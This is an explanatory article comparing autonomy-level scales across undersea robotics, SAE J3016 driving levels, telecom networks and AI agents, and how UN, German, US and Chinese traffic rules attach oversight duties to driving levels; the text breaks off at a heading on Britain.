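# Autonomy Levels Compared: Driving, Telecom Networks, Weapons and Software Agents

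## What an autonomy level is and where the scales came from

An autonomy level is a category for how people and a machine divide a task. Several industries use such levels, often numbered, but the same number means different things in different industries. Under J3016, the driving standard of the engineering body SAE International, a driverless taxi that works in part of a city is a typical Level 4 system. Under the scheme of TM Forum, an association of telecom operators and their suppliers, Level 4 can describe a phone network that finds and repairs its own faults.

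The two labels mean different things for people. The taxi's label means that nobody on board has to drive or stand ready to take over while the car is within the area and conditions it was built for. The network's label describes which parts of the work the staff have handed over. TM Forum scores five parts, which Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* lists as awareness of what is happening, analysis of why, the decision about what to do, the execution of that decision, and the intent, or the goal behind the work. A Level 4 network handles the first four and shares the intent with people. The operations team remains, with a person setting the objective and the system working out how to meet it.

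Fault repair shows how fine the distinctions between network levels can be. 3GPP, the body that writes the specifications for mobile networks, has its own version of the levels, and iTecSpec's *Generic autonomous network level* reproduces the part on faults. A Level 3 network recognises and locates faults. It also predicts certain faults and chooses a remedy for them, using control information that people supply. At Level 4, the network generates that control information too in certain scenarios. Neither level is defined by whether a person must be ready to take over within seconds, as a driver might.

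A level also applies to a particular task, not to a machine as a whole. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* applies the driving levels to features in vehicles, not to the vehicles themselves, and TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology* (2023) provides for grading "a network, or part of a network". The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's view of autonomy as a relation gives a theoretical reason for this. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises his view as follows: an agent that depends on another to complete a task is not autonomous from that other agent for that task, though it may be for different ones. "Level 4" is therefore incomplete without a description of what the machine does alone, under which conditions, and whom it no longer needs.

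### Autonomy, automation and capability

Automation is the broadest of the three words. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines it as the "independent accomplishment of a function" that a human used to carry out. The aviation researcher Charles Billings similarly defined it as a process that controls a function or task without human intervention. According to MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, his definition was widely accepted in a field where every earlier one had depended on the system at hand. Lifts and dishwashers are automation under both definitions, though neither has to choose anything.

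A 2026 interview study on workplace robots, *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, uses a common definition of autonomy, the extent to which a robot can carry out its operations "without external control". *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* distinguishes two abilities that this phrase covers. Self-sufficiency is the ability to perform a task without outside help, and self-directedness is the ability to choose one's own goals. A driverless taxi is self-sufficient at driving but does not choose where the passenger goes. Most level scales grade something close to self-sufficiency. TM Forum's scoring of intent also covers self-directedness, since a network sets its own intents at Level 5 but not at Level 4.

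Monika Simmler, a legal scholar, and Ruth Frischknecht, a management researcher, think the two ideas need separate axes. Simmler and Frischknecht (2020), in *A taxonomy of human–machine collaboration*, use "automation" for the share of the task that the machine takes over, in five steps. At the bottom the machine offers options. Further up it acts once a person approves, then acts unless a person vetoes, then acts and reports, and at the top it acts without reporting. They reserve "autonomy" for how the machine gets its results, and settle that with four questions:

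- Can an observer trace how the system gets from input to output?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Can the system learn from experience?
- Can it draw in new data, or work with other systems, beyond its original input?

A pocket calculator is at the bottom of this second axis, and a learning system with access to an internet database is at the top. Two self-driving cars can be equally automated, because neither needs a driver, but differ greatly in autonomy if one follows fixed rules while the other learns and exchanges data with other machines.

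Separating automation from autonomy is useful, but the autonomy axis gives odd results. Simmler and Frischknecht put a program with a built-in chance factor at their third level of autonomy, so a music player on shuffle arguably ranks above a self-driving car whose every output is fixed in advance. Their axis measures something closer to unpredictability than to independence. Industry standards also use the terms differently. SAE International grades "driving automation" and TM Forum grades "autonomous networks", but both mainly sort systems by how work is divided, which is Simmler and Frischknecht's automation axis. "Autonomy level" as defined above covers both.

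Capability is what a system can do, as distinct from what its owners permit it to do alone. In one of Simmler and Frischknecht's examples, a diagnostic program can either suggest several diagnoses to a physician or settle on one and order the medication. A hospital that moved the program from the second arrangement to the first by requiring a physician's signature would lower its autonomy level without changing how good it is at diagnosis. Some capabilities do not affect the level. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) notes that cars at any driving level may have crash-avoidance systems that intervene by themselves, so being able to brake by itself in an emergency does not make a car highly automated.

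The same confusion exists in medical robotics. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 paper on robots in clinical care, recommends that hospitals report four things side by side: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend or explain; how far the workflow runs without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions, can override the system and remains accountable. It recommends this because a single autonomy label can hide differences between them. Only the last item concerns authority, which a buyer can't learn about from the description "highly autonomous robot".

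### A ten-step scale for undersea robots

Most accounts trace the practice of numbering levels to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a technical report on how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms in underwater search, object recovery and manipulation. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors and moving parts that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and fully independent robots did not exist. Small computers made supervisory control possible, in which the machine handles short stretches of work by itself while a person watches, gives new orders now and then, and takes over when necessary. In one system from Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could teach an arm to turn a nut half a turn, pull gently, and repeat until the nut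 came off its bolt. The operator could stop the sequence with a button or take over the controls partway through.

The ten steps were a way to grade how automatic arrangements like these are, since a yes or no cannot describe them. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reproduces the steps in their 1978 wording. At step 1 the human does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At step 2 the computer helps to determine the options, at step 3 it also suggests one, and at step 4 it selects an action, which the human may or may not take. At step 5 the computer selects an action and "implements it if human approves". At step 6 it "informs human in plenty of time to stop it", so the action goes ahead unless the human stops it. From step 7 on, the computer does the whole job. It reports what it did at step 7, reports only if asked at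 step 8, and decides what the human should be told at step 9. At step 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

The scale measures different things at different steps. The early steps differ in who thinks up the options, the middle steps in who must agree, and the last steps in who finds out what the system did. The boundary between steps 5 and 6 has probably mattered most to later writers, because at step 6 the system no longer waits for approval and acts unless a person intervenes in time.

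The lowest level changed between the 1978 and 2000 versions of the scale. In 1978 the computer carried out the action even at that level, which makes sense for a mechanical arm on the sea bed that no human hand can reach. In the 2000 version, the computer gives no help at Level 1. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied this later version to software in which a person and a program explore data together, and found systems at only five of the ten levels. One program proposed merging or splitting groups of documents and did so when the user clicked to accept. At the highest level in the sample, the software acts and then informs the user.

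Tsamados and colleagues call the scale widely adopted and note its past use in the US Army, but they point out that there is no proper guidance on how to apply it in different settings and that even its original authors came to rely on it less. Sheridan himself later expressed some surprise at how seriously people had taken the level descriptions. The scale plausibly influenced the SAE driving levels too, though this is harder to document. *Driving Into the Future* (Hancock, 2020) attributes much of the thinking behind those levels to Sheridan's work but leaves it to others to establish exactly how they came about.

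### Four functions instead of one

A single list of steps doesn't work well for machines that do a great deal before any decision comes up. According to MITRE, Earl Wiener, who studied airline cockpits, proposed two dimensions in 1987: how much the computer monitors and how much it controls. The division that lasted came from Sheridan and the psychologists Parasuraman and Wickens. Their 2000 paper, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. Each function has its own range from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine has a position on four scales rather than one.

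Satellite navigation in a car, for example, acquires information almost entirely by itself, from satellites and traffic reports. It also analyses the information by itself, comparing hundreds of routes. It ranks much lower on the decision, near the third of the ten steps, because it only suggests a route, which the driver need not follow. It takes no action, because the driver turns the wheel. A washing machine is roughly the opposite. A person looks at the clothes, judges how dirty they are and picks a programme, and the machine then does all the washing. To give either machine a single number, a rater would have to average these positions or pick one of them.

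Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model to help designers decide which functions to automate, and how far. They argued that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so they judged a proposed design first by its effects on human performance, and second by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. A designer who follows them would hesitate to let a machine decide alone where mistakes could do serious harm, even if it gathers and sorts the information without help.

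TM Forum's five parts look much like these four functions with intent added, whether or not the telecom engineers had the earlier model in mind. Intent is a real addition, because the 2000 model starts with incoming information and doesn't cover who chose the goal.

### Describing, designing and imposing duties

People use level scales for three purposes, and a scale that works for one can fail at another. The most modest purpose is to describe a product, so that an engineer, a buyer and a journalist mean the same thing by the same label. SAE International designed its driving levels for this. *Automated Driving* (SAE International, 2014), a summary of the first edition of J3016, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The later edition (SAE International, 2021) kept "descriptive and informative rather than normative" as a guiding principle, but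 it also aimed to make the definitions useful to law, the media and public debate.

Using levels to guide a design is more demanding than using them to describe one, because a designer needs to know how people will be affected if the machine takes on another step. The FAA's standard includes a table of automation levels as a design guide, and Parasuraman and colleagues built their model for the same purpose. It is disputed whether levels can serve this purpose. The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning accept a colleague's criticism that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, which leaves what they call a "frustrating discrepancy" between the predictions and real life. The criticism doesn't apply to using levels as descriptions, because a label can accurately describe who does what even if it poorly predicts how well the arrangement will work.

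The remaining purpose is to trigger a legal duty. A legislature might require companies to get a permit before running Level 4 cars on public roads. Companies would then have money at stake in whether their cars count as Level 4, which would make it harder to rely on definitions that engineers wrote for clear communication. Simmler and Frischknecht expected that more automation would call for stricter precautions and might lead to liability, but in 2020 they still listed the effect of levels on legal responsibility as a subject for future research.

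If such a law concerns human control, it imposes an oversight requirement, which is a duty on a named party to supervise, approve, intervene, test or report that someone can check and enforce. In the diagnostic example, "The program orders medication once a physician approves" describes the program's autonomy level. "The hospital must have a physician approve every order, keep a record of each approval and show the records to an inspector on request" is an oversight requirement. The level does not specify which physician must approve, how long she has to look, or what follows if she approves everything unread. Some oversight requirements do not depend on a level. For example, a duty to test the program before its first use could also apply to one that only offers suggestions.

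Four families of scales have developed, one for each field. For driving, SAE J3016 runs from no automation to full automation, based on who drives, who watches the road and who responds when something fails. For telecom networks, TM Forum and 3GPP grade the work task by task, from a network that people run by hand to one that runs itself. For weapons, governments and scholars distinguish whether a person is in the loop (must approve each attack), on the loop (can watch and stop it) or out of the loop (cannot intervene in time). For AI agents, which are software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through tools to reach a goal, researchers and companies have proposed several newer scales that differ even in what they count as a level.

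## Driving levels: who drives, who watches and who responds to failure

The driving levels derive more directly from a 2013 study by the German Federal Highway Research Institute than from the undersea scale. The study examined the legal consequences of vehicle automation and included a set of levels. According to ISO/SAE, the committee behind SAE J3016 largely adopted those levels for the standard's first edition in January 2014 and added a sixth at the top for full automation.

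SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised the J3016 standard together in April 2021, and that edition explains in detail how to classify difficult cases. ISO/SAE began work on a replacement for ISO's version in August 2023, and the current J3016 is the ISO/SAE edition of September 2026. It keeps Levels 0 to 5 and still defines them by the roles of the person and the system, but it rewords the short descriptions. Level 3 used to be "conditional driving automation", which doesn't indicate what the person in the driver's seat has to do. Under the new wording, a human has to drive "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction" at Level 3, but at Level 4 the car can reduce the risk without a human.

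### The parts of driving

The levels divide up one job, the dynamic driving task. ISO/SAE define it as all the real-time functions that operating a vehicle in traffic requires, and they list six:

- steering
- controlling speed
- monitoring the surroundings, which includes recognising what is there and preparing to respond
- carrying out the response
- planning manoeuvres
- making the car noticeable to others with lights, horn and signals

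Deciding where to go and when to leave is not part of the task.

Object and event detection and response consists of monitoring the surroundings and responding to what is detected. A car can hold its lane and following distance perfectly and still not recognise a box that has fallen off the lorry ahead.

Fallback is the response when a fault stops the system from doing its part reliably, or when the car leaves the conditions its makers designed it for. A person who performs the fallback can keep driving if the car still works. Otherwise, they bring it to a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that makes a crash less likely when the trip can't or shouldn't continue. A system that performs the fallback always tries to reach this condition. Depending on the fault and the road, the car may pull onto the shoulder, return to its depot or stop in its lane. Fallback is a separate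 ability from driving, so a system may handle all the driving on an ordinary day but have no safe way to continue once a radar sensor fails.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is meant to work. One ISO/SAE example confines a vehicle to a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. The limits may come from the technology, but a company may also restrict its cars to places where it expects to make money.

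### Five questions and six levels

With these terms, anyone who knows how a feature is supposed to work can find its level by answering up to five questions in order:

1. Does the feature steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all of the detecting and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
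4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever the situation calls for one? If not, it is Level 3.
5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If it has no such limits, it is Level 5.

| Level (2021 name) | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Domain limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
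| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The word "sustained" in the first question excludes automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment. Ordinary cruise control also stays at Level 0, because it holds a set speed whatever happens on the road. Adaptive cruise control, which slows down for the car in front, is Level 1.

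Each question applies only if the feature has passed the one before, so the procedure has no level for features that acquire these abilities in a different order. For example, some Level 2 cars can brake to a halt if the driver doesn't appear to be supervising. Even with what looks like an automatic fallback, these cars remain at Level 2 because the driver still has to watch the road.

Level 5 is described as "unlimited", but the system only has to cope wherever a typically skilled human driver reasonably could, so it may stop and wait out a flood or a white-out snowstorm. ISO/SAE would also accept a car that works only in the United States, as long as the reason is foreign law or a weak business case and not a technical shortcoming. A driverless car is not necessarily Level 5. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) places Waymo's robotaxis at Level 4 and discusses why Level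 5 is so hard to reach.

### Levels 2 and 3: who watches

A Level 2 car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road and step in without waiting for a warning, because the feature cannot recognise or respond to some events. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of Super Cruise in a 2021 interview with Brooke and Visnic, two editors at SAE's media arm. Super Cruise, a General Motors feature, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong. A camera therefore checks the driver's face, and the feature turns itself off if the driver isn't paying enough attention. Wendling classed both Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot as Level 2.

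At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road. She becomes the fallback-ready user, who must be qualified and able to drive and must notice a request to intervene. ISO/SAE call this state receptivity and distinguish it from monitoring. A fallback-ready user can look away from the road and still respond when the car alerts her, just as people notice a fire alarm without monitoring it. She also has to react to obvious faults that trigger no alert, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left, but she isn't expected to notice less obvious ones, such as the glass falling out of a side mirror.

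J3016 sets no error rate at which a Level 2 feature becomes Level 3. A feature that drives for months between mistakes is still Level 2 if its maker designed it for a supervising driver and tells drivers to supervise. Wendling rejected the marketing term "Level 2-Plus" on these grounds, saying, "There are no in-betweens!" In her view, a maker cannot claim that a car does all the driving and also tell people to keep paying attention because it sometimes fails.

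To move the feature to Level 3, the maker would have to design it to do the complete driving task within its domain, detect when it is about to reach its limits, and alert the user in time. A low error rate provides none of this by itself, since a system can make few mistakes and still give no warning before the ones it makes. The rule has a cost, though. Two features may both be Level 2 when one needs correction every few minutes and the other almost never, and a buyer can't learn the difference from the label. (Whether people can keep watching a system that hardly ever needs them is a separate problem.)

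### Levels 3 and 4: who must respond

After a Level 3 system issues a request to intervene, it keeps driving for at least several seconds while the user gets ready. The user then either drives on or gets the car off the road. Wendling told Brooke and Visnic that a car cannot sensibly hand over in the middle of an emergency and has to manage it first.

At Level 4 the system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever the need arises, without help from the person in the car. Some Level 3 features can pull onto the shoulder by themselves when there is a clear one, but Wendling pointed out that the failure might happen on a bridge that has no shoulder. A feature that would need the person on that bridge is Level 3 everywhere, even on roads where it could pull over by itself.

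If a person falls asleep on the motorway, whether she has failed in a duty depends on whether the car is driving at Level 3 or Level 4. With a Level 4 motorway feature, an alert shortly before the motorway ends tells her to resume driving if she wants to finish her trip. If she stays asleep, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, and she has not failed in any duty because she was a passenger. A Level 3 car might sound much the same alert at the same place, but there she is the fallback-ready user, so she is required to respond and fails to do so if she sleeps through it.

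The 2021 edition also covers what happens if the person in a Level 3 car does not respond. The vehicle may have a failure mitigation strategy, which brings it to a controlled stop in its lane and switches on the hazard lights. ISO/SAE do not count this as fallback. A Level 4 car's minimal risk condition may also be a stop in its lane, so the two stops can look identical. The difference is that the Level 4 car stops as part of a response its makers designed to work without a person, whereas the Level 3 car stops as a last resort after a person has failed to respond.

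Moving from Level 3 to Level 4 can reduce a person's authority over the driving as well as her responsibilities. A Level 3 system must hand back control as soon as the user asks, since she may have felt a fault that it hasn't detected. A Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is out of a tight curve or has left a fast convoy with small gaps between vehicles. Some Level 4 vehicles have no controls for a person to use.

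### A robotaxi with remote helpers

A car with an empty driver's seat may be only Level 3. In editions of SAE J3016 before 2021, vehicles designed to run without a driver on board could only be Level 4 or 5. ISO/SAE now also allow them at Level 3 if the fallback-ready user is somewhere else and can take over through a wireless link. This change was part of a longer development. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), a report for the standard's tenth anniversary, describes how J3016 began as common terminology for engineers and later expanded to recognise the human roles in driving automation.

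For robotaxis with remote staff, the 2021 edition distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it can't manage, but the car still does all the driving. For example, a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A helper looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time from elsewhere. ISO/SAE do not count remote driving as driving automation.

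Wendling described to Brooke and Visnic a robotaxi stuck behind a double-parked car, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. She said the robotaxi is Level 3 if a person at the operations centre steers it around the car with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends instructions and the robotaxi carries out the manoeuvre.

Her joystick example is harder to fit to the written standard than it sounds. ISO/SAE describe a delivery vehicle on a closed campus that has a failure, parks itself at the roadside, and then returns to its yard under a remote driver's control. They still call it Level 4, presumably because it had reached safety by itself before anyone took over. A robotaxi that stops safely behind the double-parked car and waits for a remote driver looks similar. The better test is probably whether the design relies on a person for the fallback,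 not whether anyone ever drives the car remotely. ISO/SAE apply that test elsewhere, assigning Level 3 to a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback.

Remote assistance leaves a larger gap, because its definition sets no limit on how often a car may ask for help or how many cars one helper may serve. A fleet that needs advice on every trip can have the same level as one that needs it once a month, although the first depends far more on its staff. The level also doesn't cover how well the helpers do their job. A separate SAE International document, *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), covers how to train, qualify and assess them. ISO/SAE avoid the word "autonomous" partly because, they argue, a driving system that relies on outside parties for important functions is better described as "cooperative".

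### The maker's intent and the feature in use

A driving level expresses what the manufacturer designed a feature to do and what it expects of the user. ISO/SAE state that levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could conclusively identify a feature's level. Manufacturers normally base the level on what they know from design, development and testing, and they are supposed to explain the feature's limits to users, for example in the owner's manual.

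Poor performance therefore doesn't automatically change a level. A feature designed as Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it can't handle one road. Someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

A test vehicle's level depends on the design the company means to produce. A Level 4 system is therefore still Level 4 when the company tries it out on public roads with a test driver who watches constantly and intervenes if necessary. If a second company sells a car with nearly identical software but intends its customers to supervise it permanently, that car is Level 2. In both cars a person sits behind the wheel and watches the road, so during testing the two people have much the same job and a bystander would see no difference.

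Classifying by intent makes sense because drivers need to know their role before they set off, and a classification by performance would change with every software update and every lapse in performance. But it makes outsiders depend heavily on the manufacturer's account, and a manufacturer may have reasons to prefer one level over another. Wendling thought two pressures from outside the standard, the risk of legal liability and the attention of competitors, would deter a company from presenting a Level 2 feature as Level 3.

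Levels apply to features, not whole vehicles, so a car's level can change with the feature in use. Suppose a commuter's car has a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a Level 4 feature for parking. She drives to the motorway herself, at Level 0. In the jam she switches on the Level 3 feature and becomes the fallback-ready user. When the traffic clears, the car prompts her to take over and she is the driver again. At the car park she gets out, and the car parks itself using the Level 4 feature. Calling this "a Level 4 car" would be wrong for most of the trip, and dangerous if she believed it in the traffic jam. The feature's level also describes the vehicle only when the vehicle never has a driver on its normal trips, as with a robotaxi.

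### What the numbers don't imply

J3016 describes its level numbers as nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that they are names and do not rank the levels by merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival. For example, driverless airport shuttles are Level 4, and they have run for decades on enclosed courses where barriers keep everything else out. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic on open roads in bad weather is a much greater technical achievement. A proper description of a feature therefore includes its operational design domain as well as its level. ISO/SAE acknowledge that the two are independent and that they were merged into one set of levels for simplicity.

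The levels are ordered, so calling the numbers only names goes a little too far. Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 gives the system another part of the work, and Level 5 removes the limits on where it can do that work. ISO/SAE write of a "step-wise progression through the levels". A higher number means that the system has taken over more roles from the person within its domain, not that the car is safer or cleverer. ISO/SAE don't allow fractions such as 2.5, because they would make it unclear who has which role.

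By its own terms, the standard is also voluntary and has no legal force, and its technical meaning of "driver" may differ from the legal one. ISO/SAE say that a feature that doesn't meet the definition of Level 4 just has a different level, and that it would be wrong to conclude that it is "non-compliant" or "unsafe". The 2026 ISO/SAE edition adds that the document "is not a safety standard".

Wendling defended the levels to Brooke and Visnic in similarly modest terms, as a convention that "could be other than it is" but is at least comprehensive and coherent. Critics have objected to the levels since 2014, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews their criticisms and the history of the standard. Regulators use the levels despite the disclaimers, which were probably never meant to prevent this, since one stated purpose of J3016 is to help lawmakers decide which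 systems a rule should cover. China has now used the levels this way in GB 44721-2026, its first mandatory national safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, whose final text was public by September 2026 (TechNode, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*, 2026).

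## How traffic law attaches duties to driving levels

A driver who sleeps through the takeover alert in a Level 3 car has failed in her role under J3016, but J3016 doesn't provide for fines, inspections or court proceedings. A regulator who wants to enforce that role must specify a duty, who bears it, a trigger that an official can check and a sanction. Driving laws define these differently, and several of the most important laws did not yet apply in December 2026.

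| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the main duty | Sanction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | A car drives itself in lane on motorway-type roads | Manufacturer | No approval | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 185 | A system performs the whole driving task | Manufacturer | No approval | Adopted June 2026 |
| German Road Traffic Act | A driver uses a highly or fully automated feature | Driver | Ordinary liability as a driver | In force since 2017 |
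| US crash-reporting order | A serious crash with Level 2 or higher automation in use | Manufacturers and operators | Civil penalties | Three-year renewal requested May 2026 |
| California permits | A company tests or deploys an autonomous vehicle | Manufacturer | Loss of the permit | New rules adopted April 2026 |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | A vehicle has a Level 3 or 4 system | Manufacturer | No production, sale or import | Applies from July 2027 |
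| UK authorisation scheme | A minister authorises a vehicle as self-driving | Authorised company | Civil penalties, suspension or withdrawal | Not yet in operation |

### Approval rules for carmakers

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane on motorway-type roads. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties that apply the regulation. In these countries, a manufacturer needs official approval for a type of car with such a system. Mercedes obtained the first approval from the German authority in December 2021. The regulation requires the system to drive "instead of the driver" and "manage all situations including failures", according to the copy hosted by the automotive data company MarkLines.

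When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand, the UN term for a request to intervene. Any built-in screen she was using for something else immediately switches off. She then has at least ten seconds to take over, according to *Automated Vehicles: joint report* (2022) by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. If she doesn't respond, the car must be able to stop by itself. It must also check during the drive that she is available, and record the date and time of each activation, deactivation and transition demand.

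J3016 specifies only that a Level 3 user get enough time to respond. An inspector can test a ten-second minimum, but the evidence for that figure is thin. A literature review for the UK's Department for Transport found that some earlier reviews described ten seconds as adequate, but that researchers had not agreed on a single takeover time. The data requirements were also modest at first. In 2022 the car did not have to record its location, and the Law Commissions warned that its collision detection might miss a crash with a pedestrian.

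UN Regulation 157 originally allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and lane changes, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). This greatly enlarged the operational design domain without changing anyone's duties. The regulation also lets each country decide whether a driver can be prosecuted for what the car does while it drives itself.

Level 2 has its own UN rules, for "driver control assistance systems", which cite J3016. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, a system that temporarily provides only steering or only speed control drops from Level 2 to Level 1. Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 may let the driver disengage from driving. With a Level 2 system there is "no transfer in the driver's responsibility". The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 therefore determines whether a manufacturer may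 legally offer a feature that lets drivers stop watching the road.

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted broader rules, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They consist of Regulation 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which countries write into their own rules. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

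Both apply to systems that perform the entire dynamic driving task. A lane-keeping rule can list the behaviour required on a motorway, but no list could cover every road a robotaxi might use. Under the global regulation, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must instead run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and monitor it after sale. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough.

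Regulation 157, dated June 2020, entered into force about seven months later. At the same pace, Regulation 185 would enter into force in January 2027. Newly Possible's *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that seven sponsors, including China, the European Union and the United States, already asked in November for a mandate to amend both documents, with a first set of drafts due by January 2028.

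### Duties on the person in the driver's seat

Germany's 2017 amendments to its Road Traffic Act allow a driver to turn her attention away from the road while a highly or fully automated feature drives. She must remain *wahrnehmungsbereit* (ready to perceive) and take over when the car prompts her or when "obvious circumstances" show that the conditions for using the feature no longer hold. The car must alert her with a "sufficient time buffer", which the law does not specify in seconds.

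The German duty to notice obvious circumstances could require more of a driver than J3016 does, since J3016 doesn't require a Level 3 user to monitor the road. When the upper house of the German parliament considered the amendments, its examples of obvious circumstances included important road signs and bad weather. By those examples, a driver who was reading when it began to snow could break German law while fulfilling her J3016 role.

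France similarly requires users of Level 3 cars to take back control immediately to obey a police officer or make way for an emergency vehicle. Australia's National Transport Commission recommended that users respond to emergency vehicles "without undue delay". This standard is more forgiving, but a court would have to decide how much delay is undue.

The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these duties. Someone listening to loud music may not hear a siren, and someone who isn't looking at the road is unlikely to notice that the car has ignored a sign. They suspected that lawmakers might base such lists on what the systems can't do rather than on what a distracted person can notice, which would let manufacturers blame users for the systems' failures. They proposed instead that the car should recognise when it has left its domain and issue a transition demand. The 2023 changes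 to Regulation 157 moved partly in this direction by adding requirements on how the system responds to emergency vehicles.

### Crash reports and permits in the United States

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) attaches a reporting duty to driving levels through its Standing General Order of 2021, which applies to the companies it names and serves. They must report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it switched itself off just before the collision. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, these include crashes that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

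The level affects who has to report. Only manufacturers must report for Level 2 systems, but for automated driving systems, which start at Level 3, operators such as robotaxi companies must report too. NHTSA found that companies had reported some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa. Because the order covers both, companies still had to report serious crashes involving mislabeled systems. The errors mainly harmed the statistics, which are meant partly for comparing the two kinds of system. If the order had covered only Level 3 and above, the same mistake could have left a crash out of the record altogether.

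A third amendment in 2025 eased some reporting duties but kept the order's basic structure, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA had announced plans for a permanent rule. In May 2026, NHTSA asked for approval to reinstate report collection for three years in its notice *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

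In California, a manufacturer needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test autonomous vehicles on public roads and another to deploy them. The department adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that allow vehicles over 10,000 pounds for the first time. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes the rules as stricter on permits, safety cases, reporting and enforcement. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, so two companies with identical Level 4 cars can have different duties if only one carries passengers for hire.

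### China's rules for Levels 3 and 4

China uses the level numbers more directly than most countries. Its mandatory standard GB 44721-2026 applies to passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not to automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive driver. At Level 3, it must also monitor whether the user is able to take over. From 1 July 2027, a manufacturer may not produce, sell or import a vehicle that does not meet the standard. A separate mandatory standard for Level 2 applies from 1 January 2027, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026).

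The Level 3 permits China has granted so far are much narrower than the level suggests. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 models for conditional use on public roads. According to China Daily's *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*, a Changan sedan may drive itself at up to 50 km/h, in traffic jams, in a single lane and on specified expressways in Chongqing. An Arcfox sedan may do so at up to 80 km/h on designated expressways in Beijing. A buyer cannot tell from "Level 3" alone whether she may use the feature on her way to work.

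A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law defines an automated-driving vehicle, without using a level number, as one that performs the entire driving task in the driver's place within its design operating conditions (the Chinese term for the operational design domain). When the function is off, the law would treat the car as an ordinary one. If the car breaks a traffic rule while the function is on, the manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation unless it proves that the automation was not involved. Manufacturers would also have to prevent anyone from activating the function outside those conditions. The National People's Congress took comments on the draft until 26 September 2026 and had not enacted it by late November, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*.

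Local rules have gone further on remote staff, for whom J3016 sets no minimum number. Shanghai's measures for testing and demonstration, in effect since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for up to three vehicles with approval. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company must send someone to it within 15 minutes. Inspectors can check staffing and response times against these limits, which a Level 4 classification does not specify.

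### Britain's self-driving test

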